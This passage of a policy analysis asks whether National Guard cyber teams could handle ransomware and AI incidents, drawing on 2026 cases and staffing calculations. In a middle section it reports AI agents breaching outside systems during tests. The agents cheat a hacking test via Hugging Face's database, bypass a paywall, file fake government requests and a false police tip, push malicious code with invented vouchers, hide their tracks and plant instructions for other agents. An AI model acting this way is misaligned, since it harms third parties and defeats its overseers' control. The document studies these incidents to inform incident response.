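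A fair comparison would match similar victims of similar attacks, some with Guard help and some without. Minnesota has begun to collect data that might help. It has required public agencies and government contractors to report cybersecurity incidents since December 1, 2024, according to *Minnesota's 2025 Cybersecurity Incident Report* from MNIT, the state's IT agency. But two Guard call-ups, in St. Paul and Winona County, are far too few for statistics, so several states would have to pool their reports. An attack on many towns at once, like the one in Texas in 2019, would be more informative because every victim faces the same ransomware and the Guard cannot reach all of them on the same day. Researchers would still need to allow for the Guard going to the worst-hit towns first.

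States could learn more from each call-up by recording a few things while it is happening:

- **Hours from the request to arrival, and from arrival to the first work on a system.** St. Paul's Guard members arrived within hours but started installing security software in city buildings days later. The city's own documents disagree on whether that was August 1 or August 2.
- **Who completed each task.** The city knew that 81 percent of its devices were done by August 6. A simple log could have shown how many of those the Guard had finished.
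- **Which services were waiting for that task.** Otherwise a large amount of work can look like a large amount of time saved.
- **What the work would have cost elsewhere.** A state could compare its spending on Guard pay and travel with a security firm's price for the same job.
- **How bad the damage was when the victim asked for help.** Researchers need this to compare an attack on one server with an attack on a whole city.

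The third measure is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a city has 4,000 devices to secure and its staff can do 200 a day, so the job will take 20 days. If the Guard doubles the pace, the job takes 10. But if the city can't reopen until investigators confirm that the attackers are gone, and that takes 15 days, the Guard's help lets the city reopen five days sooner instead of ten.

Investigations delayed Nevada's recovery in this way. Galluzi said a major obstacle was that staff could not release machines from quarantine until they knew what the attackers had touched. More people to reinstall software would not have helped much at that stage unless some of them could also do forensic work. Extra people probably helped more in St. Paul, where employees and their devices had to go through a slow security process.

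### Federal audits

An outside auditor would be well placed to collect these measures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined the Guard's cyber units, but it mainly looked at whether the Pentagon knew what the units could do.

GAO's *Defense Civil Support* (2016) found that the Defense Department had not kept a database of the Guard's emergency response capabilities, including its cyber capabilities, as the law required. The report warned that federal officials might be unable to find the right Guard unit quickly when civilians asked for help. It also criticised the exercises meant to prepare for such requests. Some took place in classified settings that kept participants out, and few included other federal agencies or the companies that run critical infrastructure.

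GAO recommended a database and a large national exercise. The Pentagon only partly agreed, arguing that its existing arrangements were good enough. GAO has since closed both recommendations as implemented. For the database, it cited improvements in how the National Guard Bureau informed others. During preparations for the 2020 elections, for example, the Bureau briefed defence and homeland security officials on the types of cyber unit in each state. For the exercise, GAO accepted a series of tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a scenario.

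This is progress, but GAO does not mention in its explanation that anyone built the database. In an emergency, a briefing on the types of unit in each state is also less useful than a current list of who is available and what they can do.

The Pentagon still had trouble counting its cyber forces in 2025. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) identified 434 organisations with almost 61,000 military and civilian staff. Auditors had to send questionnaires to 134 organisations to get that total, because the department had no ready way to identify the units and people involved. They then found 360 more organisations that were not on their original list. The audit covered the whole department, so it doesn't mean the Guard's records are equally poor.

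Auditors also left out people who did cyber work in units with another main purpose, because the Pentagon could not reliably identify them. A governor looking for AI skills could have the same problem. A Guard member who studies AI models in a civilian job but drives trucks in uniform would not appear on any list of cyber units, so the state would have to ask its members directly.

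## Whether ransomware skills carry over to AI incidents

A Guard team that has rebuilt a county's servers after ransomware can already do much of what an AI incident would require, such as disconnecting affected machines, copying evidence and restoring files from backups. But it has probably never had to work out whose AI model was acting on a network, or whether the model would do the same thing again.

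Several incidents in 2026 give a first idea of how much those missing skills matter. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had acted on other people's systems without permission. Most of the agents were in training or testing, often with some safeguards switched off, so these incidents are only partly comparable to an agent going wrong inside a state office. They are still the best record so far of how such incidents are discovered and who can stop them.

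### Who noticed, and who could stop the agents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its systems in mid-July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

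OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been taking a test of their hacking ability and had looked for the answers in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity on its side. By the time the two companies' teams spoke, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. The agents had also used accounts on four other online services, and only OpenAI could deal with the models themselves. OpenAI later deactivated the most capable one, a research prototype.

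A state team could have added little at Hugging Face, which had better defences against AI agents than almost any public agency. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), points out that the victim was an AI company that used AI to defend itself, and that a similar intrusion elsewhere could easily have done more damage. At a county hospital, a Guard team could have done much of the containment and clean-up that Hugging Face's staff did, provided someone there had noticed the intruder.

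That is a big proviso. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic told the victims on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

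A fourth victim waited even longer. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that another Claude model broke into a third party's system in January and that Anthropic's first review missed it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, which ended the immediate danger. No state team could have helped before July 27, because a victim who hadn't noticed an intrusion would not have asked the governor for help. Afterwards, some of the work was familiar. One intrusion had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, so someone needed to check what else the model had accessed and change the exposed passwords. State law would determine whether soldiers could do that work for a private company. Virginia's 2026 bill, for example, covers only private operators of critical infrastructure.

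The fastest response came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

They then found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, going back to July 25. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

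AISI was running the agents, so it did not have to trace the source, and it stopped them without waiting for the developers. A county that runs its own AI agent could do the same if it were monitoring the agent. Even AISI learned of the behaviour from general security monitoring, three days after it began, and has since decided to build monitoring that follows agents as they work. A state team could have added almost nothing here. The useful help came from a sceptical programmer and from GitHub, which hosted the project and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind.

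The October disclosures involved state governments directly. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and published a report on October 9. Police in Philadelphia also received a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a homicide tip to a local police department in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

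In Virginia, Anthropic's agents submitted fake public records requests to the state's Department of Education. A department spokesperson described an influx of "nonsensical or incomplete" messages over several months, according to WHRO's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia's education department* (2026). A clerk who received such a request would more likely blame a crank or a spam program than suspect an AI company's test. Governor Spanberger said the state understood that the agents had accessed no sensitive information, Fox-Sowell reports.

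Georgia's case was different because the agent obtained data. In *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) report that Claude collected vote totals that the state sells to the public. It got past the paywall but did not touch the voter registration system or change any records. Anthropic told the Georgia secretary of state's office weeks before the public heard about the incident. According to an unnamed source, federal officials urged the office to disclose it sooner, but the office did not. State officials said there had been no foul play, according to the headline of Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026).

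The Associated Press' *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's models had also probed government websites, including that of the federal Education Department's civil rights office.

An agency can block unusual traffic to its website, but only Anthropic could change what its models did next, and it restricted some of their internet access during training. A state technical team could have compared website records across agencies to see whether the same agents had visited other agencies' sites, and helped clerks separate fake requests from real ones. A few analysts from a state's regular IT staff could do that in a few days, so sending soldiers would be excessive.

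These cases suggest that a call-up may not follow its usual order. In a ransomware attack, the victim knows something is wrong and asks for help. In these cases, several victims learned about the incident from the developer, weeks or months late. The White House now says that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, though Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how it would enforce this. A state therefore needs someone to answer developers' calls and tell real notifications from hoaxes. It could also ask the developer to do or pay for some of the repairs before calling up anyone.

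### Which tasks the Guard can do

The table takes the work that the Institute for Law & AI expects of responders in an AI crisis and breaks it into smaller tasks. Nobody appears to have published a test of a Guard team against an AI agent, so the ratings are judgements based on past Guard missions and the incidents of 2026.

| Task | Skills it needs | Can a Guard team do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating networks | Disconnecting machines, disabling accounts, mapping what they can reach | Now |
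| Preserving evidence | Copying logs, disks and memory before they change | Now for ordinary evidence; training needed for an agent's instructions and transcripts |
| Restoring services | Rebuilding machines, recovering backups, checking data | Now, if clean backups exist |
| Identifying the model | Recognising an agent's behaviour, tracing its accounts, matching them to a developer's records | Training needed to collect the clues; only the developer can confirm the match |
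| Reading the developer's logs | Searching very large sets of transcripts | Only the developer; trained members could interpret extracts |
| Restricting or shutting off the model | Control of the accounts or computers that run it | Now for an agent on the victim's own systems; only the developer for a model it hosts |
| Judging whether it will act again | Testing the model's behaviour under many conditions | Only the developer, with help from outside specialists |

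**Isolation and restoration** carry over best. In Colorado, the ransomware came back because staff had missed other tools the attackers left behind, and that lesson applies almost unchanged to AI incidents. AISI found that one agent left accounts and instructions where other agents could find them, and that later agents used them. A team that removes only the first agent it finds could see the incident return, as it did in Colorado.

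Responders also need to preserve evidence quickly. When someone publicly challenged the agent that was pushing malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A Guard team used to hackers who delete logs would know to make copies early and keep them elsewhere, but it might not know to save the written instructions the agent had received, the list of tools the agent could use and the record of its reasoning. Those files can show whether an agent misread an order or followed a bad one, and an office that hastily cancels the service could lose them.

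Identifying the model is harder. Hugging Face had expert staff and could tell that the intruder was an AI agent, but still didn't know whose agent it was when it published its disclosure. Guard members could learn to collect the details a developer needs to find the matching activity, such as exact times, network addresses, account names and any text the agent wrote. They would then have to send these to several developers and wait for replies.

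A developer may have to search more records than a state team could read. Anthropic's wider review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A state team therefore has to rely on the developer's search, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. When a developer reports that it found nothing, the team should ask which records the developer searched.

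State attorneys general can instruct an AI company to preserve its records. IST notes that a group of them did this with OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. National Guard units don't have that power, so a lawyer from the attorney general's office may be as useful on the first day of an incident as another analyst.

A county can usually stop an AI agent it runs itself by disabling the agent's accounts, but stopping the same model everywhere requires the developer. Even the developer can't do this if criminals have downloaded a freely available model and run it on their own computers. The response then looks much more like a ransomware case, and the Guard's existing skills cover more of it.

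Ransomware skills carry over least to **predicting what a model will do next**, which developers also struggle to do. In Anthropic's three July cases, each model reacted differently to signs that it had reached a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic thought the pattern might mean that newer models behave better, but warned against drawing much from three isolated cases.

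The Hugging Face case is evidence against ransomware skills carrying over. Earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, while later ones got past it. A vendor's routine update could therefore make a month-old safety assessment obsolete. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to help assess its models' behaviour, so a Guard team could hardly be expected to do that work alone.

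A county may be able to reopen without predicting what the agent will do. It can check the agent's accounts and network connections to see what the agent can still reach. If the agent can't reach anything, the county can restore its services while specialists spend weeks studying the model.

None of the 2026 disclosures shows how the Guard would handle an AI system that fails in use without being attacked. If a software update made a 911 centre's AI system rank heart attacks as routine, Guard members could help the centre return to the previous version or its old paper procedure. A search for intruders would find nothing, so finding out why the ranking changed would mean running the system on past calls and comparing its answers with the right ones. That takes people who know statistics and emergency medicine.

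### What Guard training covers

Cyber Shield 2026, the July exercise in Arkansas, trained people for the first three tasks in the table. The New York and New Jersey team got similar practice in February by responding to a simulated attack on an electric utility. Both exercises prepared people to find a hostile intruder and keep essential services running, which would also be useful against an AI agent.

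The artificial intelligence in Cyber Shield's programme could have been anything from a class on AI tools to an AI agent loose on the practice network, so it doesn't show that Guard members have trained against such an agent. The exercise is also unlikely to have drawn on the incidents of 2026, because Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion the same month as the exercise and the federal guidance on rogue AI agents didn't come out until October.

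The most important change to a ransomware exercise would be to remove the malware. Ransomware responders often search for known malicious files, as Colorado's staff did with SamSam. An AI agent that misuses access its owner gave it may leave no such file. Trainees would have to spot an approved account behaving unusually, such as by editing records at 3 a.m. faster than anyone can type. Some Guard members will already have this skill, because human intruders also work through legitimate accounts they have stolen.

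An exercise could also make the team deal with an AI developer. Someone would play the company's security officer, ask for evidence the team had forgotten to save and refuse to hand over other customers' data. The team would have to decide whether to ask the developer to shut off the model, knowing that a hospital in the next county also used it. In 2025, IST ran discussion exercises about an AI developer losing control of a model, and found that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities. A state could adapt these exercises cheaply, since they need little more than a room and the right people.

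It is unclear how much training Guard members would need. A short course might be enough for collecting evidence and saving transcripts, since both build on what cyber specialists do now, but testing a model's behaviour is a separate profession.

### Attacks at machine speed

One objection is that human responders are too slow. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) found that, in cases from December 2025 to August 2026, attackers who used AI could work faster and against more of a victim's systems, with fewer resources. The agents inside Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. At that rate, agents would take thousands of actions before a Guard team arrived the next morning.

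This is a strong argument against relying on the Guard for the first hour. Whoever runs the network has to contain the agent, as AISI's staff did, because nobody else is close enough. But the Guard has rarely had that job even against human attackers. In Colorado it arrived nine days after the ransomware first struck and was still useful, because removing the malware and rebuilding the network took weeks, and rebuilding would be no less necessary after a faster attack.

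Responders can also disconnect the network. This is a crude defence against an AI agent's speed, but the agent can do little once the network is down. St. Paul shut down its whole network in 2025, and Suisun City did the same in 2026. Residents lose services during a shutdown, so the decision belongs to a mayor or county executive and is much easier if that person has thought about it beforehand.

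The other reply is that responders can use AI too. Hugging Face's language models sifted security alerts and helped flag the intrusion, according to IT Brief Australia. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents helped investigators rebuild the timeline, find which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Reading the log once would have taken ten analysts about 29 hours each, at a minute per event.

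Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked tasks involving malware and incident response, so it switched to GLM, an openly available model. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider use of its models. A Guard team that first tried its AI tools during an emergency could run into the same refusals, so it should arrange access in advance or bring a model that runs on its own computers. Running its own model would also keep residents' records away from an outside company.

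A responder's AI tool could read hidden instructions left by an agent while sorting through that agent's files. One of the agents in AISI's tests tried to plant such instructions for other AI systems to follow. The team should therefore let the tool read copies of the evidence but not change accounts or restart machines, and people should check its conclusions. AISI used both automated scanning and expert reading in its own investigation.

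Hugging Face's success shows that AI can help skilled defenders keep up. It is weaker evidence that AI would help a part-time team at a county office with poor records and unfamiliar software, since Hugging Face builds AI tools and was investigating its own network. Local governments are only starting to try the technology. Fox-Sowell reports that in September the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, began a pilot with OpenAI to see whether AI could help these governments find and fix security weaknesses, which is closer to prevention than to emergency response.

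### An AI agent in a county benefits system

Suppose a caseworker in a county of 60,000 people finds on a Tuesday morning that 212 closed benefits cases have reopened overnight, each with a polite note explaining why. The county's IT director traces the changes to the account of a company that scans documents for the benefits office. The account made a change every few seconds until dawn. Payments to 3,000 households are due on Friday.

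The scanning company's own AI agent may have misinterpreted its task. Criminals may have stolen the account and used it to run their own agent, perhaps to create false payments. Or the agent may come from an AI developer's test, like the ones that reached government websites in 2026. The IT director can't tell which, but she takes the same steps in the first hour in every case. She disables the account, disconnects the benefits server without switching it off, and holds Friday's payment file. Then she calls the scanning company and the state's emergency managers.

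By late morning a Guard officer is asking by phone what else the account could reach and when the county last made a backup. The governor's lawyers draft an order that refers to a disruption of public benefits rather than an attack, because nobody yet knows whether there has been one. The county signs an access agreement that lets the Guard copy case files but forbids sending them to any outside AI service.

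Four Guard members arrive that afternoon. They copy the logs and ask the scanning company to save everything it has on the account, including any instructions it gave to an AI agent. A model on the team's own laptop sorts 40,000 log entries, and two members check everything it flags and a sample of the rest. They find that someone or something created two more accounts on Monday night, and the team disables both. The IT director would probably have found the accounts eventually, but she has been answering calls from the county commissioners since nine.

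On Wednesday morning the scanning company admits that it switched on an AI agent the previous week, and names the model's developer. The state sends the developer the times of the changes, the account details and the text of several notes. That afternoon the developer finds the matching activity. The scanning company had told its agent to clear a backlog of unread documents. The agent treated each unread document as a reason to reopen a case, and it created the extra accounts to work faster. The developer suspends the scanning company's use of the model.

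If the developer had found no match, the state would have had to ask other developers on Wednesday and treat the case as a possible crime. The FBI would have wanted the evidence, and the server would probably have stayed offline past Friday.

As it is, the team restores the database from Sunday night's backup, and caseworkers re-enter the genuine changes they made on Monday. The caseworkers also review all 212 cases by hand, because the soldiers know how to rebuild a database but not how to decide who qualifies for food assistance. Some of the cases did need to be reopened, because the unread documents contained new information. On Friday morning the county sends the payments from a list its own staff have checked.

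The benefits director would like the agent back because of the backlog. The Guard's captain can tell her that it no longer has access to anything in the county, but not whether it would behave better with new instructions. An AI specialist on a state retainer offers to test it on copies of old cases over the next two weeks, with the developer's help. Until then, the caseworkers will read the documents themselves.

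At the handover on Friday afternoon, the captain gives the IT director the evidence copies, a list of every account the team disabled, and the direct phone number of the developer's security officer. Nobody has yet checked whether the agent sent letters to any of the 212 households. The IT director assigns two clerks to find out, and the Guard members go home.

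## Whether enough teams could arrive in time

The county in that example asked for help in the morning and had four Guard members by the afternoon. If 200 counties had asked on the same morning, most would have had to wait. Supporters of the Guard value it as surge capacity, which is hardest to provide when one event hits many places at once.

An event like this happened in July 2026, when hackers attacked water systems in at least a dozen states. The states seem to have handled it without the Guard.

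### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

On Monday, July 27, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Attackers had shut down the controls for the well and the plant, which left the city's 1,700 residents with only the water in the tower. The city asked people to use less water. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

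Braham was one of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota where investigators found malicious activity. That count includes places where nobody lost water. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the system running while its communications were down (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*).

The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Many were connected directly to the internet, and some still had default passwords. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects, and CISA (2026) adds boil-water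 notices and long periods of manual operation. Authorities in Clayton County, Georgia, said low pressure and a boil-water advisory there might have been part of the same campaign (Williams, *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, 2026).

The known scale of the attacks grew over several weeks. The FBI had reports from seven states by July 30, and within days the total reached twelve. CISA later said in guidance that it had seen attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed systems during July. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) dates that guidance to August 21. The number of utilities targeted is unknown because one utility can own several systems, although SecureWorld's headline reads *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

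Officials suspected Iran, though by mid-August the US government had not formally blamed anyone. None of the accounts suggests that the attackers used AI. The case is relevant because so many places needed attention in the same week.

The table shows who responded in three of the states. It draws on FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, Casey (2026), ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) and My9NJ's *New Jersey water departments targeted in cyber incidents; systems now secured* (2026).

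| State | What happened | Who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | More than 30 systems affected; one plant offline for a few hours | Local operators and the state IT agency, with health, environment and public safety agencies, the FBI, CISA and the EPA |
| Michigan | Nine systems attacked; all kept operating safely | Local operators fixed the problems; state police and the environment department advised utilities; the FBI investigated |
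| New Jersey | Two systems temporarily lost some remote monitoring or control | Utility staff switched to manual operation; the state's civilian cyber centre worked with the FBI and CISA |

No public report appears to describe a Guard call-up in any affected state. A governor could have used a few specialists without announcing it, but Minnesota's Governor Walz has been willing to send the Guard. He sent it to St. Paul in 2025 and to Winona County in April 2026, a day after the county detected ransomware, according to MPR News' *Walz authorizes National Guard to help Winona County respond to cyberattack* (2026).

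The most likely explanation is that the water utilities didn't need soldiers. Their own staff knew the equipment and could run it by hand, which gave them time to disconnect the controllers and regain access. In St. Paul, by contrast, thousands of devices had to go through a security process before the city could fully reopen. According to Audacy, Minnesota's IT agency said its response to the water attacks "worked as intended". The agency was judging its own work, but the short outages support its claim.

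So the attacks didn't test how quickly the Guard could reach 30 towns, but they do suggest that a fallback procedure can replace a lot of surge capacity. If a 911 centre can return to paper when its AI system fails, it may be able to wait a week for a specialist instead of needing one within an hour.

The next attack may be harder to fix by hand. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin he couldn't recall another attack that had affected operations at so many targets at once. Yet these attackers had picked easy targets. If they had also damaged the software on each controller and the computers around it, a small utility would have needed outside help for days.

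### Money and staff in the states

Many states have little to spare for such an event. In September 2026, NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, and the technology contractor GDIT published a report on states' ability to protect critical infrastructure. State authorities said in the report that they needed more money, federal support and staff to protect water, energy and healthcare, according to *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026). Both organisations have an interest in that finding, because NASCIO represents officials who would receive the money and GDIT sells services to governments.

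A 2026 survey by NASCIO and the consulting firm Deloitte covered the chief information security officers of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Only 22 percent were extremely or very confident that they could protect public data, down from 48 percent in 2022. They trusted local defences even less, and the share who were "not very confident" in local governments and public colleges rose from 35 to 63 percent.

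Confidence is an imperfect measure, since an official who learns about new threats may feel less secure without being worse defended. The budget answers are more concrete. No security chief reported a budget cut in 2024, but 16 percent did in 2026. The share reporting an increase of at least 6 percent fell from 40 to 22 percent.

Fewer states now contact federal organisations when they have an incident, a drop that Deloitte links to federal cuts. Only about a fifth of states are moving ahead with a "whole-of-state" approach, in which the state supports bodies outside its own government, such as towns, schools and hospitals. One state security chief said their state had no security operations centre and paid vendors to do that work.

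A state like that would probably need the Guard sooner than California would. But states pay for Guard members on state active duty, so a tight budget makes a long call-up harder to afford.

### How long 40 people would take

How many places could a state's Guard team help at once? Nobody appears to have published an estimate, so the calculation below is an illustration with made-up but plausible numbers. It starts with 40 people, about as many Guard members as Texas used in 2019, and assumes that:

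- each site needs three or four people for about a week, including travel
- all the teams start on the same day and move to a new site when they finish
- every site needs a visit, and nobody else is available to make one.

With four people per site, the force can form ten teams and finish ten sites a week. It would need three weeks for 23 sites, the number of victims in Texas, and 20 weeks for 200 sites, about twice the number of systems CISA counted in July. The table shows how the result changes with smaller teams, fewer people, or AI tools that halve the time at each site.

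| Force | Teams | Time for 23 sites | Time for 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, four per site | 10 | 3 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 40 people, three per site | 13 | 2 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 40 people, two per site | 20 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Half the members available, four per site | 5 | 5 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 40 people, four per site, AI tools halve the work | 10 | 1.5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Half the members available, four per site, AI tools halve the work | 5 | 2.5 weeks | 20 weeks |

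In the first row, the average site among the 200 waits 9.5 weeks for a team, and the last ten sites wait 19 weeks. Either wait is too long for a benefits office with payments due on Friday.

Texas did much better than the table suggests. All 23 local governments were operational within eight days, but many other responders helped, and the Guard normally hands over well before recovery is complete. Ten teams working alone would have to make three rounds of visits to match that result, spending about 2.7 days at each site. Even at that pace, they would need almost eight weeks to cover 200 sites.

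Part-time soldiers would also have to go back to their jobs. The Guard spent about two weeks on the responses in Maryland and St. Paul. If each member serves for two weeks, a 20-week mission needs ten groups of 40, or 400 people. That is close to the number of cyber specialists the Guard activated nationwide in 2025 for intrusions into state and local networks.

Finishing 200 sites in one week, with four people at each, would take 800 specialists from the start. That is about a fifth of the Guard's cyber personnel nationwide, and far more than a single governor is likely to command.

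The assumption that AI tools would halve the work is probably too optimistic. AI can read logs far faster than people, as Hugging Face found, but it doesn't shorten the drive to a rural water plant or the wait for a county official to sign an access agreement. A team that doesn't know the network may also need longer to check the AI's conclusions.

Visiting fewer sites would save the most time. If local staff could handle 180 of the 200 sites, ten teams could finish the other 20 in two weeks. In the water attacks, local operators and civilian agencies apparently handled every site themselves. An AI incident might also require few visits if the sites share a supplier. When a bad update disrupts 200 dispatch centres, the company that issued it may be able to restore the old version everywhere, so the Guard would only need to visit the centres with lasting damage.

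The state still has to find out which 20 sites need help, and Texas made a similar assessment before it assigned its Guard members. Spending an hour or two on this is well worth it if it avoids sending a team to a town that has already fixed its own servers.

### Why some members would be unavailable

The governor may not get all 40 people. Three of the Guard's 23 cyber protection teams are always committed to US Cyber Command, and other members may be away on federal duty. Those three teams total only 105 to 117 people, a small part of the national force, but a state whose own team is among them could lose its largest group of trained responders for months.

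Governors use the Guard for many other jobs. *Balancing Act* (Sylvester, 2025), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes Guard members staffing New York prisons during a strike and, elsewhere, standing in for schoolteachers and monitoring public transit. Sylvester argues that frequent state missions strain support and logistics units and leave less time for training.

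The article doesn't mention cyber specialists, and a governor has little reason to assign a malware analyst to work in a prison. Lost training and a state headquarters already busy with a flood seem to be bigger risks to a cyber response.

Skills and experience also vary between states. The Minnesota unit that went to St. Paul was eight years old and had never before deployed to an attack on computer systems in the state, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune. North Carolina had activated its Guard for ransomware seven times by 2021.

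An experienced team may still lack the skills an emergency requires, since someone who has rebuilt dozens of office servers may never have worked on a pump controller. McLaughlin's sources describe decades-old industrial equipment that operators can't update on demand and for which the manufacturer may have no fix. Guard members practised on industrial systems at the Cyber Shield exercise in July 2026, but its roughly 1,000 participants were spread across units nationwide.

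A shortage of one skill can delay the whole response. Suppose every site needs someone who can interpret an AI agent's transcripts, and the state has two such people, who can each finish one site a day. They will need 100 days to cover 200 sites, however many network specialists the governor sends. Borrowing two more people with that skill would help more than borrowing another team of 40 without it.

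### Members whose employers need them too

A call-up is most likely to take people their employers need when the same emergency hits both the employer and the state. The National Guard Bureau says many Guard cyber professionals have civilian expertise in utilities, engineering and information technology. During an attack on water and power companies, those companies would want their own engineers at work.

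During the attack on St. Paul, the city's security chief, Stefanie Horvath, stayed in her civilian job although she was also a senior Guard officer. The Guard could easily spare her because the city was the only victim and 34 other members went there. In an incident with 200 victims, many more members might stay in their civilian jobs.

There appear to be no published figures on how many Guard cyber specialists work for utilities, hospitals, local governments or technology suppliers, or on how many members states have excused from a cyber mission because their employer was a victim. The conflict between Guard duty and civilian work is real, but how much it would reduce a state's force is unknown.

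In the illustration, if a fifth of the members had to stay with their employers, the remaining 32 would make eight teams, which would need 25 weeks instead of 20 to cover 200 sites. One fifth is a guess, and the true share would depend on the event. An attack on a few school districts might affect none of the members' employers, while a failure at a large cloud company could affect most of them.

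A state can find out more by asking the members of its cyber unit where they work and whether their employers could spare them. It could then agree with the main employers before an emergency on whom they would release and for how long.

Sometimes a Guard member should stay at her civilian job. An engineer at the company that made a faulty dispatch system might be able to help all 200 centres from her own desk, but would help only one at a time as part of a Guard team. The adjutant general needs to know that before calling her up.

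### Borrowing a team from another state

A state that runs short of teams can ask other states for help through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined. The compact applies to emergencies that the affected state's governor has declared, including those caused by a "technological hazard". A serious failure of an AI system could therefore qualify even if nobody attacked it.

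A request normally works like this:

1. The governor of the affected state declares an emergency.
2. The state's emergency managers describe the help they need, including the number of people, the place and the length of the mission. They can ask by phone but must confirm the request in writing within 30 days.
3. Other states offer teams and estimate what they would cost.
4. The two states agree on the mission and its terms, and the team travels.
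5. The lending state sends a bill afterwards, unless it has decided to donate the help.

The visiting team keeps its own commanders, while emergency managers in the borrowing state direct its work.

The borrowing state usually pays for the team's work, travel and damaged equipment, so a state that has just cut its security budget may hesitate to borrow 20 people for several weeks. The lending state is still responsible for compensating its own members if they are injured or killed.

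The compact treats visiting responders as agents of the borrowing state when someone sues. It protects them from liability for acts in good faith, but not for wilful misconduct, gross negligence or recklessness. If a visiting soldier accidentally wiped a county's records, the soldier's home state would probably not have to pay. The compact doesn't cover who may copy residents' data, so the team would still need an access agreement with the county.

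The borrowing state recognises professional licences from the lending state, subject to any limits the borrowing state's governor sets. This matters most for people such as nurses. Cyber specialists generally don't need a state licence to rebuild a server, but an engineer on the team who inspects a water plant might.

There is little evidence of states using the compact for cyber help. Colorado's use of workers from other states in 2018 resembles an ordinary request under the compact, but no published account appears to describe a Guard cyber team crossing a state line under the compact to help a hacked town. Forscey and Ruiz wanted states to practise lending each other cyber teams, which suggests that the process was unfamiliar in 2019.

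The compact is also less dependable when many states are in trouble at once, because a state may keep whatever it needs to protect itself. After a tornado, neighbouring states usually know they are safe. In July 2026, the attacks hit South Dakota and Michigan as well as Minnesota, and other governors couldn't know whether their states were next. A governor might then reasonably refuse to lend a ten-person team.

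### Helping from a distance

A team doesn't always have to travel. PubKGroup reported that a Senate draft of a defence bill would create a pilot programme letting Guard cyber units in one state remotely help another state's government or Guard. The House draft did not include the pilot. Remote work would let a lending state keep its people at home and recall them at once if it came under attack.

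Remote help is most valuable on the first day. If 40 specialists each called five sites, they could reach all 200 before evening. They could tell staff which machines to disconnect and what evidence to save, and decide which sites needed a visit. Some staff would give wrong answers, as happened in one Texas town, so the callers would have to check again.

The specialists could then work on copies of logs from many places and warn every site when they found something at one of them. If two people working remotely can support four sites at once, again for a week each, 20 pairs would cover 80 sites a week and finish 200 in three weeks. Teams of four that travel would take 20 weeks.

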